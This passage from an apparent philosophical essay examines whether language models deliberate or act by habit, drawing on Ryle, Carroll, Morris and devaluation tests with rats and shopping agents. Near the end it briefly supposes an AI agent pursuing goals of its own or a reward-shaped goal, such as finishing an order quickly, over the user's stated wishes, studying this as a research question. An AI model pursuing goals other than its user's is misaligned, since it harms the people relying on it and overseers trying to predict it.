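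There is evidence that transformers can learn computations of the second kind. Researchers trained one on short programs in which a variable might take its value from another variable, which took its value from a third. It used shallow shortcuts early in training, but later learned a general method for following such chains, whatever the variables were called. The evidence is less clear for large language models. They can form a general circuit for logical arguments, but their knowledge of the world can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable.

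Millière and Buckner conclude that the case that language models reason is "somewhat tenuous" on more demanding accounts of reasoning. On less demanding accounts, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that these models can reason in principle, if not in practice.

Gottlieb and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that any thinking language models do is purely associative, though they do not claim that the models think. Their test is what can change the transition from one thought to the next. Associations, they say, respond only to certain non-rational interventions, and so do language models.

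An agent that stops buying noodles as soon as it reads that they made the user ill seems to be a counterexample, because it has changed its choice in response to a reason, without retraining. But training may have taught it to avoid whatever a prompt describes as harmful, so the new choice could still be an association with the wording. The proposed devaluation test would avoid this problem because no wording the model had seen would link the tool to the token's loss of value. A model that still avoided the tool would have combined two facts it learned separately, which is hard to explain as a single learned association.

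### Deliberation made of habits

Even if a model combines facts in this way, each step it writes is still a trained response, and the model does not deliberate about how to deliberate. A chain of thought might therefore seem to be just a long series of habits.

The same objection would apply to people. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle criticised the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first thinks intelligently about how to do it. Thinking is itself something people do well or badly. If all intelligent activity needed intelligent thought beforehand, that thought would need an earlier one, and so on, and nobody could ever start. Some thinking must therefore be intelligent without any deliberation before it.

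Boghossian's condition faces a similar regress, which Lewis Carroll described in an 1895 dialogue. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were another premise, a person would have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which would add yet another premise. At some point the person has to draw the conclusion without adding a premise.

A process can therefore be deliberation even if its smallest steps are not deliberative. In the example of the rat and the lever, the model-based value of pressing after the food has lost its worth is 0.8 × 0 = 0. A person doing this calculation would know from long practice that anything times zero is zero, so the multiplication is a habit. But its result depends on the food's new worth, and so does the choice based on it.

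Ryle's argument does not show that every series of habits amounts to deliberation. Long division, for instance, involves no comparison of outcomes. Whether a series counts as deliberation depends on how its steps fit together, and in particular on whether a different result in the comparison would have changed the final choice.

Habits can also affect which options a person considers. Morris (2022), in *Habits of thought*, found that people who had been rewarded for setting a particular goal or thinking of a particular option kept doing so, even when they knew the earlier rewards were irrelevant to the present decision. Morris explains this as model-free learning applied to mental operations, such as planning how to get coffee, instead of outward actions, such as reaching for the cup.

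Such habits make planning manageable. Suppose a decision takes four steps, with ten possible actions at each. A planner would have to compare 10⁴, or 10,000, sequences to consider them all. If habit narrows each step to three promising actions, only 3⁴, or 81, sequences remain, and the planner can choose among them by their consequences. In Morris's experiments, however, people relied on planning alone when they chose between practised sequences of button presses.

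The drawback is that a planner cannot choose an option that never comes to mind. Something similar seems to have happened in the run where MiMo-V2.5 never tried the group of tools that worked. Comparing the options it did consider more carefully would not have helped. To test whether a model deliberates, researchers therefore need to examine which options it generates separately from how it chooses among them. A model might generate options by habit but choose among them by comparing consequences, as people often do.

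### Whose goal the model pursues

Goal-directed control also requires a goal, and a language model could be serving several. One is the user's goal, such as getting ingredients for dinner. Another is producing responses that score well, which training rewarded. The model may also have acquired goals of its own, meaning outcomes it tends to bring about across many situations, whatever the user asks for.

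Reward shapes a model's weights during training, but the resulting model may or may not represent the reward or try to obtain it. Similarly, natural selection favoured rats that ate when they were hungry because those rats had more offspring, but a hungry rat presses a lever to get food rather than to have offspring.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to have goals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using "goal" in a sense that does not assume a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent that a room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that goals in the fuller sense of desires require stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that it remains open whether the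 models' behaviour is stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find the way models play games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence that it is.

Patrick Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, falls between these two. A system is an agent if it can learn to select actions because they help achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify as agents, but most of them lack desires because their designers specify their goals.

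Goal-directed control does not seem to require a goal of one's own. An assistant who books flights for a manager compares prices, connections and arrival times according to what the manager wants. The assistant may not care about any of these things, but is still deliberating. If the manager decides that price no longer matters, the assistant chooses a different flight. A language model can meet the first condition in the same way, by basing its choices on what an outcome is worth to the user.

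A system can have a goal and still fail the second condition, which is that its behaviour must change when the effects of its actions change. If an electrician wired a thermostat so that its "heat" signal turned on the cooling, the thermostat would keep sending that signal as the room got colder. Consciousness is a separate matter, since a system could compare actions by their consequences without having any experience of doing so.

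Whose goal an agent serves affects how researchers should interpret a devaluation test. A hungry rat wants the food, so making the food unpleasant removes its reason to press the lever. If a shopping agent keeps buying noodles after the user has said that they cause illness, it may be acting from habit. Or it may have learned to pursue something else, such as finishing the order quickly, and noodles may still be the fastest choice. In that case the experimenter has devalued an outcome the agent was not pursuing. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could also make noodles slower to order. An agent that then switched to rice would be goal-directed, but pursuing a goal other than the user's.
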